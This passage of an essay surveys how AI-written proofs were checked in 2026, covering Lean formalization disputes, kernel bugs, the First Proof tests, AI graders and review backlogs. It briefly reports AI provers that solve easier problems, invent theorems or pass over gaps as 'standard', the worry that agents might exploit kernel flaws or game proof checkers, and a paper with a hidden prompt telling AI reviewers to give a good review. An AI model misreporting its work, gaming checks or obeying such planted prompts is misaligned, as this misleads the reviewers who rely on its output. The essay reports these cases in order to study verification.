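| "For every" and "there is" in the wrong order | Kepler conjecture: a constant that may differ from one packing to the next |
| A substitute for the usual statement | Kepler conjecture: density in a finite container, not in all of space |
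| A local definition of a standard idea | OpenAI's 218 definitions |
| A narrower range of objects | Connes's conjecture: a condition tested only on spaces from one of Lean's size levels |
| A condition proved for an object that may not be the intended one | Connes's conjecture: the disputed group |
| A private model of computation | OpenAI's own Turing machines and NP |

The first example comes from one of the most careful formalizations ever made. According to Kallel and El Louadi, N. Scharf pointed out in 2017 that Hales had bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

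π/√18 + c/r,

where c depends on the packing. The intended theorem has one c for all packings. If c = 1 worked for all of them, no packing could fill more than about 75 percent of a ball of radius 100. If some packing needs c = 1,000, its bound at that radius is more than 10, which is useless because a density is never above 1.

Kepler's conjecture still follows after the change. For any one packing, c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the density in all of space is at most π/√18, or about 74 percent. But a kernel can't determine which of the two theorems the author meant, and a reader can easily miss the difference between "for every packing there is a c" and "there is a c for every packing".

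### The disputed counterexample to Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Connes conjectured that this can't happen if the groups satisfy two conditions. The first, called ICC, is that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates g⁻¹xg. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), limits how the group can act on certain spaces. One of OpenAI's ten results was a pair of different groups with the same algebra, with a 37,000-line Lean proof that both groups meet the conditions.

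Within a day, a critique claimed that one of the groups meets neither condition. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026) lists the critique's possible explanations: the Lean definition of property (T) might not be Kazhdan's, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one OpenAI described.

The critique came with Lean code too. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer quotes, both of its objections compile with "zero errors and zero sorry". So each side had formal proofs that Lean accepted. Lean can't accept two contradictory theorems unless its kernel is faulty, so at least one side's code had to be about something other than the group its author described, and nobody could tell which side's by compiling the code again.

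Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found the dispute still unresolved. A mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique, and other readers had found an apparent mistake in its group theory. The critique's text seemed machine-generated, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Some people had asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223 lines and published a verdict.

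The evidence now favors OpenAI. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) describes OpenAI's construction as producing infinitely many different groups that satisfy both conditions and share an algebra, which directly contradicts the critique. The paper also gives a pair of groups that disproves Connes's original conjecture, but that pair alone would not show that OpenAI's code was about the right groups.

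Another of the ten results, that a non-sofic group exists (roughly, a group that finite permutations can't approximate), had a much easier reception. Its formal statement needs only three local definitions. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls that colleagues e-mailed him about the result the day after it began to circulate. He saw that his work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part in the proof, and he explained the main ideas online a few days later. It helped to have a reader who already knew the methods, and the shorter list of definitions may have helped too.

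### Can software judge the match?

As Kallel and El Louadi argue, formal proof alone can't settle whether a formal statement matches the informal one, because someone has to judge any formal version of that question. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

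That result covers all possible texts, and ordinary papers may be much easier. Similarly, Maurer proved that his sorting program stops, even though no method solves the halting problem for all programs.

Neither argument shows that the judge has to be a person. An AI system can read a paper and its Lean code and give an opinion, though it can be wrong, as a referee can. On Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, agents compared the pages with the 26 Lean files behind them. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the agents found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove. Such a review is less reassuring if the same model wrote the formal statement, because it may misread the theorem the same way twice.

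Authors can make a statement easier to judge. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer. When a new definition is necessary, authors can prove simple facts about it, often called test lemmas. In the twin prime example, someone could test the condition on 3 and 7, a pair that should fail but passes. A definition of property (T) should include every finite group and exclude the integers under addition. A definition of the smallest sporadic group should produce a group with 7,920 elements.

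Two people can also formalize the theorem independently and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This catches slips, but not a misunderstanding they share.

All this takes time, and some enthusiasts want to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favor a large, coordinated effort but expect a poor one to do "lasting damage". A bad definition in a hastily written library could affect every theorem stated with it.

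Kallel and El Louadi also want journals to appoint a reader for the formal statement and publish that reader's name. Nobody has this job at present, and they doubt that enough people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to do it for every new result.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Compiling the code is usually simple, although Buzzard had to borrow a large computer to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Changes to Lean can also stop code from compiling. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, and the instructions for one of them left out which release to use.

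Code can compile without proving the intended statement. For example, its author may have added the conclusion as an axiom or changed a definition the statement depends on. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) proposed a safeguard in which one person writes the statement and leaves the proof blank, an untrusted person or AI system supplies a proof, and a program confirms that the statement has not changed.

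A tool called Comparator now checks a submitted proof against the original statement and a list of permitted axioms. OpenAI supplied the files needed to run it on the August results.

Comparator leaves some cases to people. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true and leaves a blank for the answer. A solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Lean would accept this proof, although it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. The documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

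### When the formal proof differs from the written one

After these checks, a referee knows that the theorem is true but may not know whether the proof in the paper is right. To test this, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write in Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. But x − 1 is negative when x = 0, and the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization. Lean accepted it, so a referee who took this as a check of the original would have passed a faulty proof.

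They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two differences. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation for a function that repeats in two directions. In the paper, m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to control m derivatives of the solution. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result.

The paper's argument for m + 4 is short. It writes the input as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers, and |k| is the size of that pair. For large |k|:

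- Having m + 4 derivatives makes the wave at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
- Solving the equation multiplies it by at most about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|ᵐ.

This leaves 1/|k|³. The number of pairs of size about r grows in proportion to r, so their total contribution is about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over all r is finite. The Lean proof instead uses 1/|k|⁴, which requires another derivative. So the paper's stronger claim appears to be correct, given the paper's earlier bound on the effect of solving the equation, but Lean has not checked that claim.

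The second difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of a velocity, while the Lean version also depends on how quickly that velocity varies from place to place. The two proofs use different methods, and neither bound easily implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude, fairly, that it needs the same refereeing as any other paper. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem with its own versions of these bounds, so the differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 can't rely on the Lean proof for the printed version. In its repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of "the results", which need not use the same arguments as the paper.

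ChatGPT reported each difference after about three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the texts by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### How far to trust the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel.

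de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda did not have the same fault. It had a different one, which its developer had fixed a week before the report, but Kumar's disproof had passed an older version. De Moura concludes that independent checkers are still worth using, provided people keep them up to date.

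Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was more skeptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a fault that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He thinks systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although these faults were found through a deliberate search rather than a disagreement between checkers.

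Only a program that bypasses the normal way of writing Lean proofs could reach the faults de Moura describes, so an honest author was unlikely to run into one by accident. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail through a wrongly formalized statement than through such a fault. Some people worried that an AI agent might look for a fault in the kernel when it could not find a proof, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

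Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof covers con-leche's design but not the software that turns its code into a running program, so Breitner also had AI translate it into another programming language. The same hidden fault is unlikely to affect both versions. Since October 2026, users have been able to recheck their work with both versions, nanoda and a fourth checker using a single command. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

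De Moura says that the current way of running independent checkers does not scale to the largest proofs, and one project already has more than 50 million lines.

The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Hales offers mathematicians some reassurance about Lean's logic, which differs from the set theory most of them learned, by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner showed how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, and correcting the kernel's code would not remove it.

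## Controlled tests of AI-written proofs: typical errors and who can spot them

When an AI system writes an informal proof without Lean code, someone has to check it by reading it. Announcements are a poor guide to how often such proofs are right. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not". In a controlled test, the organizers choose the problems in advance and experts grade every answer, so the failures count too.

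### From the olympiad to unpublished lemmas

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 language models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest high-school students. Two graders marked the answers to each problem on a seven-point scale. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the points. A common error was calling a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it.

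These scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

Contest problems are a special kind of mathematics, written to be solved in a few hours. So eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project that uses lemmas from its contributors' own unfinished papers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten of these lemmas on February 5, 2026 (*First Proof*, 2026). Each had a human proof of about five pages or less, which the team kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems.

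The team first tried the best public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. Its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, chose the best of several attempts, and had ChatGPT help with verification. The company's chief scientist at first thought six of the ten answers were probably right. Within a week, OpenAI had changed its mind about one of the six after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

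Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, seems to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the two companies solved at most eight, and everyone using public models solved three in total. These figures come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which also quotes the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

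This first round had no assigned graders. Mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers found some answers nearly impossible to vet.

### Two rounds with referees

For the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt and no human help. Thirty experts then met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and read 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees judged each answer.

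In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave the referees a test for how serious a gap in a proof is. A gap needs only minor revision if the referee is so sure a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would have to check the fix. Otherwise the answer needs major revision or fails.

By this standard, 5 answers were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major ones, and the editors rejected 19. So 17 of the 39 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. At least five of the 22 failing answers included a statement that they were incomplete.

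The third round, in October, had ten problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. This time a wrong answer could lose points. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system gains on average by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five of the problems.

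| System | Passed, June | Correct, October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic team, several models) | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | – |
| MerLean | – | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | – | 3 of 10, with 5 declined |
| Humanize (open-weight model) | – | 0 of 10 |

The problems were different each time, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Technical faults also made ProofCouncil lose an answer in June and corrupted some of Momus's runs. Still, every problem in October had at least one correct solution, according to First Proof (2026), while in June no system made much progress on the metric geometry problem.

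The two rounds also allow a rough comparison between checking a proof and finding one. Each June referee read about three or four answers in two days, or half a day per answer. The people who set the problems had taken anywhere from an afternoon to four or five months to solve them, so checking was usually much faster than it had been for a human to find the proof. But GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cost $36 in total, or $3.60 each, which is far less than half a day of an expert's time costs.

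### Answers to problems nobody had solved

First Proof's referees could compare the answers with a known solution. For an open problem there is none. In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers led by Tony Feng had an AI system attempt 700 problems of Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. An AI verifier narrowed the results to 212 candidates, and experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

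| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as Erdős intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The number in the middle row is large because a problem as printed may leave out a condition that specialists take for granted, and the answer can be trivial without it. Even among the 13, eight problems already had solutions in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom later avoided grading by hand by requiring answers in Lean. In their test of 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and four other models solved none.

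### Characteristic errors

Some wrong answers rest on a false lemma stated with complete confidence. The seventh problem in the February round was to determine whether certain symmetry groups can arise from a particular kind of closed space. The models' proofs used the Lefschetz number, a whole number computed from how a map acts on the holes of a space. If a space is compact, which roughly means that it doesn't extend to infinity, any map that moves every point has Lefschetz number zero. The proofs relied on a version of this lemma that doesn't require compactness, and that version is false.

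Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, refuted the lemma with the number line. Shifting the whole line to the right moves every point, but the shift's Lefschetz number, as defined in the models' proofs, is −1. He also knew of examples that had every property the proofs used but not the one they were meant to establish, so he could tell no proof of this type would work.

Other answers cite a theorem that doesn't exist or is weaker than the proof requires. In June, Larry Guth of MIT set a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. All three referees noticed that no such result appears there.

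ChatGPT made a subtler error on the question of whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have two different long-run equilibria. It cited a result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. The difference matters because a second equilibrium could be concentrated entirely on the exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

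The June referees also kept finding answers that worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest step as "standard". In an example from February, the problem was to smooth a surface made of flat faces. The model smoothed it separately near each corner and along each edge, then had to show that the pieces fit together. It claimed that one can choose regions around the edges that don't overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who set the problem, could tell there had to be a gap because the proof never discussed whether the choices were compatible, but he still had to read carefully to find it.

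Finally, a model may solve an easier problem than the one it was given. One February problem asked for a single function that works for every member of a family. Some answers constructed a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Some, but not all, of these answers included a statement that the result was weaker than the one requested.

Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run frequencies match certain formulas. She ruled out transition rules that use the formulas, because a standard method can then produce a chain with any frequencies. For instance, if two states should occur 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, the process can always leave the first state and leave the second with probability 1/2. The models' best answer used this method anyway. Other answers replaced her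 formulas with a related family that already had a published solution.

### Why these errors are expensive to find

Referees save time by relying on an author's record, but an AI system's record is a poor guide to its next answer. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for one problem and made up a theorem for another.

Good writing is also a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. A person who writes fluently about tropical geometry has usually spent years learning it. The referees found ChatGPT's answer to the June problem in that field lucid and readable but missing the crucial step. They judged UCLA's answer to a problem on lattices completely correct, though one found it quite difficult to check line by line. Abouzaid told Scientific American that some mistakes would almost make one say, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

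Referees can still catch many errors by going straight to the hardest step, because the model has often skipped it. But they can no longer trust the rest. Litt warns that models also make crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, which an expert would normally skim. Referees also need to check the references by opening the cited papers. The June referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the answers. Citations had improved by October, but First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate ones.

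Some quick checks work as well as ever. Momus's answer to Guth's problem relied on two inequalities about the sizes of the boxes. A referee noticed that enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so some choice of c makes the inequality false, whichever side is supposed to be larger.

A wrong answer can also take longer to judge than a right one. ProofCouncil's answer to the tropical geometry problem used a "fact" that it attributed to the literature. The referees established that the fact wasn't there, but they thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They then debated whether the answer deserved rejection or major revisions.

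### How well AI graders find the errors

An AI grader can accept a wrong proof or reject a right one. Accepting wrong proofs was the obvious problem in 2025, when two models graded answers to the US math olympiad and inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) shows how this can happen, using answers by students:

| Experts' mark, out of 14 | Gemini's mark | What Gemini did |
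|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Credited a wrong function that happened to have the right minimum |
| 1 | 7 | Treated a fragment as a complete alternative method |
| 9 | 14 | Inferred missing algebra from a correct final result |
| 5 | 10 | Noticed the gaps but deducted too little |

These are chosen examples, so they don't give an error rate. In the third example, Gemini did what referees often do when they can see how to fill a gap themselves.

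Asking the same AI grader again may not help. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes an answer that human graders gave 0. An AI grader gave it an average of 5.25 over 16 attempts, and the majority vote was 6. The grader deducted points because the answer defined its central object wrongly, but gave full marks to later steps that depended on that definition. The attempts agreed closely because they shared this mistake. The paper's method for choosing among grades, MABGrader, selected 0.

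AI graders can also object to the wrong thing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* examines one of Aletheia's answers to Weinberger's problem, which contains a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity. A checker built on GPT-5.4 was liable to object instead to the assumption that the groups are linear, which specialists accept by convention in this setting. The same objection could have led it to reject a valid proof. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers had to state the convention and remove a second proof that depended on the first.

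AI checking still seems useful. In October, ProofCouncil, which has several models work on each problem and check the results, got two more answers right than GPT-6 Astra alone, although part of the gain may come from having more attempts. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, about fifty times as much as Astra alone.

How much a reader can trust an AI grader's approval also depends on how many of the proofs it grades are correct. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and catches four out of five wrong ones. If 10 of 100 proofs are correct, it will accept 28, and 18 of those will be wrong. The proportion of wrong proofs was similar among the Erdős answers, which had also passed an AI check. If 90 of the 100 are correct, as in ProofCouncil's October result, the same grader will accept 92, and two of those will be wrong. That last figure is too low if the errors that better systems still make are harder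 to spot.

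## AI-generated proofs in circulation: who does the checking in 2026

First Proof recruited its referees before the answers came in, but nobody has the job of reading an AI-written proof that a company publishes on its own website. In 2026, such proofs were checked by experts the company had invited, by proof assistants, or by whoever took an interest.

### A short proof with invited readers

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For every ε > 0, the number of pairs should stay below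 n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. For infinitely many n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The proof treats the points as complex numbers and chooses them from a number system that contains many numbers u of absolute value 1. Adding any such u to a point gives another point one unit away, so each point has roughly as many partners as there are numbers u, after allowing for points near the edge. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, while the model used a sequence of ever larger number systems in which the number of suitable u grows fast enough. Number theorists already knew how to construct such systems, but hardly anyone had thought of using them for this problem.

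The same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter proof with their comments on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The paper has nine authors, although Kallel and El Louadi name only five. One of the nine, Daniel Litt, says that OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew this part of number theory, and that he was soon convinced. Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in the subject. He suspects people would have been less willing to go through the details if it had been a bit longer.

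Having nine authors does not mean that nine people refereed the proof, however. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail. Most other mathematicians relied on the people who had checked it. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard recalls that he knew many of those who vouched for the proof and trusted a few of them.

The readers also improved the proof. The model had used many primes at one step, and Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The published version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still refutes the conjecture. Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014.

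Checking looks clearly easier than finding here, since mathematicians had failed to settle the question for eighty years but checked the answer within days. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, is less sure, because she believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, because most people thought the conjecture was true.

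Gowers suggests a way to estimate how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct the proof in time t after receiving a hint of k yes-or-no answers. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty of finding the proof is something like 2ᵏ + t. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-answer hint, but it is worth more when everybody expects a proof. On this view, a written proof is a very large hint, and the gap between finding and checking depends on how much of it the experts needed, which Gowers thinks was rather little here.

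Jacob Tsimerman's experience is evidence against Wood's belief. He had looked for a counterexample of this kind and thought of letting the number systems grow, but he found the construction intimidating and made no progress. Because this was one person's brief attempt, it can't settle what a whole group would have done.

Formal checks came later. On May 28, Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) that its AI system had formalized the result in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a second formalization from June, which has 14,831 lines, compared with roughly 33,000 in the first. Both assume two earlier theorems without proving them. The developers of the second formalization compared their statements of these theorems with the original sources by hand.

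According to Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean benchmark still listed the problem as unsolved in June, perhaps because of those two assumptions. Somebody later submitted a formal proof from plby's repository *Erdos90* to the benchmark, long after mathematicians had accepted the result.

### Proofs that arrived already checked

OpenAI's ten results in August came with Lean proofs from the start. One result was that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, presumed that the proof was correct because of the Lean code, according to comments quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yuen guessed that he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, but would still not know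 why anyone would have thought of the approach.

In September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which a large team of AI agents had found in 88 hours. A kernel checked the proof's Lean code, which one person would need about 1,700 hours to read in full. That is nineteen times as long as the agents took, though the ratio exaggerates the difference in labor because many agents worked in parallel.

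In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained that the company had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper in May. She pointed out that a person who leaves out a reference may never have seen the earlier work, whereas a model has in some sense seen all of it. Lean cannot detect missing credits, so referees still had to check for them after the proof had passed.

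In November people used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contains a short statement of the hypothesis, so a formal proof of that statement leaves readers few definitions to examine. The August result on Connes's conjecture left them more, and it led to a long dispute.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

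OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI warned in its notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

Sources give different figures for how many manuscripts came with Lean code. On October 8, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162, or 22 percent. In November, Xena put the share at around 45 percent, which would be about 325. Both could be right, since OpenAI had promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. The later figure better reflects the current collection. Neither figure shows how many main theorems Lean has checked, because some of the code proves only part of a paper.

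OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had affected three papers, and he expected people to find more errors.

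After one day, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, needed changes. This figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because nobody can referee 722 papers in a day. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but that is weak evidence in Lean's favor, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals and most of the collection had no Lean code at the time.

Five weeks after the release, readers had only partly examined the collection. Buzzard wrote on November 12 that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the statements were right and that the code proved them. He had no reason to think these checks would fail.

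### How a backlog grows

Kallel and El Louadi explain the delay with a simple model. If *B* is the money spent each month on generating proofs and *g* is the cost of generating one, then *B/g* new claims arrive each month. If *H* is the number of hours experts can spend on checking each month and *a* is the number of hours needed to check one claim, then experts clear *H/a* claims each month. When *B/g* is larger than *H/a*, the number of unchecked claims grows every month by the difference.

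OpenAI said that the tokens for its ten August solutions would cost about $2,000, so this example sets g at $200. That excludes failed attempts and the cost of writing the Lean code. Suppose people spend $20,000 a month generating proofs in one field of mathematics, which produces 100 claims. If the field has twenty specialists who can each spare five hours a month, and a check takes four hours, roughly Yuen's afternoon, they can check 25 claims a month. The backlog then grows by 75 claims a month and reaches 900 after a year.

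| Change to the example | New claims needing a check, per month | Claims experts can check, per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 900 |
| A claim costs $100 | 200 | 25 | 2,100 |
| A check takes one hour | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A claim costs $20 and a check takes one hour | 1,000 | 100 | 10,800 |
| Only one claim in ten needs a check | 10 | 25 | 0 |

Kallel and El Louadi argue that g is heading towards zero while nothing drives a to zero. But the backlog can shrink if a falls fast enough to keep up with g, even if a never reaches zero. Formal proofs can reduce a greatly, since a reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the statement and its definitions. How far they reduce it is uncertain. The statement about Connes's conjecture takes an afternoon to read, but Kallel and El Louadi write that a specialist would need days to judge whether it is faithful.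 At two days per claim, the twenty specialists in the example would get through about six a month.

AI can also rewrite a long proof as a short one. If the short version is complete, a reader convinced by it does not need to check the original. Mathematicians accepted the unit distance result largely in this way, though people did much of the rewriting.

AI systems can also serve as referees. Gehrunger suspects that authors already use them to check papers before submission, which would save other people from spending time on the errors they remove. Another weakness of AI referees at journals is that authors can try to manipulate them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction in a figure telling any AI reviewer to give a good review. The instruction was in tiny type the same color as the graph. The paper was published, and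 the publisher later retracted it. Such instructions don't affect a Lean kernel because it checks only the formal proof.

Another assumption of the model is that somebody has to check every claim. Mathematicians have never done this. As De Millo and colleagues pointed out, they ignore most published theorems. An unread proof does little harm until somebody relies on it, and that person has a reason to check it. OpenAI's three withdrawn papers show the risk of waiting, since two of them already relied on the faulty construction. They also show that one successful check can settle several claims.

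Referees say they spend an average of ten hours on a paper, so checking all 722 manuscripts in the October release would take 7,220 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of mathematicians could easily share that work, but few of them are qualified to read any particular manuscript. An expert on graph theory, for example, cannot help with a paper on von Neumann algebras. The backlog is therefore likely to be worst in small fields that are hard to enter.

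A company could also pay for the checking. At an assumed $100 an hour, a four-hour check costs $400, twice as much as generating the claim in the example. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on major results by AI. Such funding can persuade specialists to spend more time checking, but training new specialists takes years.

### Making authors responsible

Many mathematicians would rather not leave the checking to the market. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that AI can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that this puts the review system under growing pressure. The declaration grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025 and was published on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

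Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of what they publish, whatever tools they used. They should disclose those tools, give precise references and, where feasible, supply formal proofs to help reviewers. Reviewers who use AI should say how. The drafters also suggest that mathematical organizations could require a human description of the central arguments, or an outside review before submission. They accept press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review but not as a replacement.

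profbachman's blog post *The Leiden Declaration* praises much of this but objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The distinction is useful because precise references and formal proofs make any paper easier to check, while a rule that only humans may be authors does not make a proof more reliable. Such a rule does give readers someone to question, as Katz questioned Wiles.

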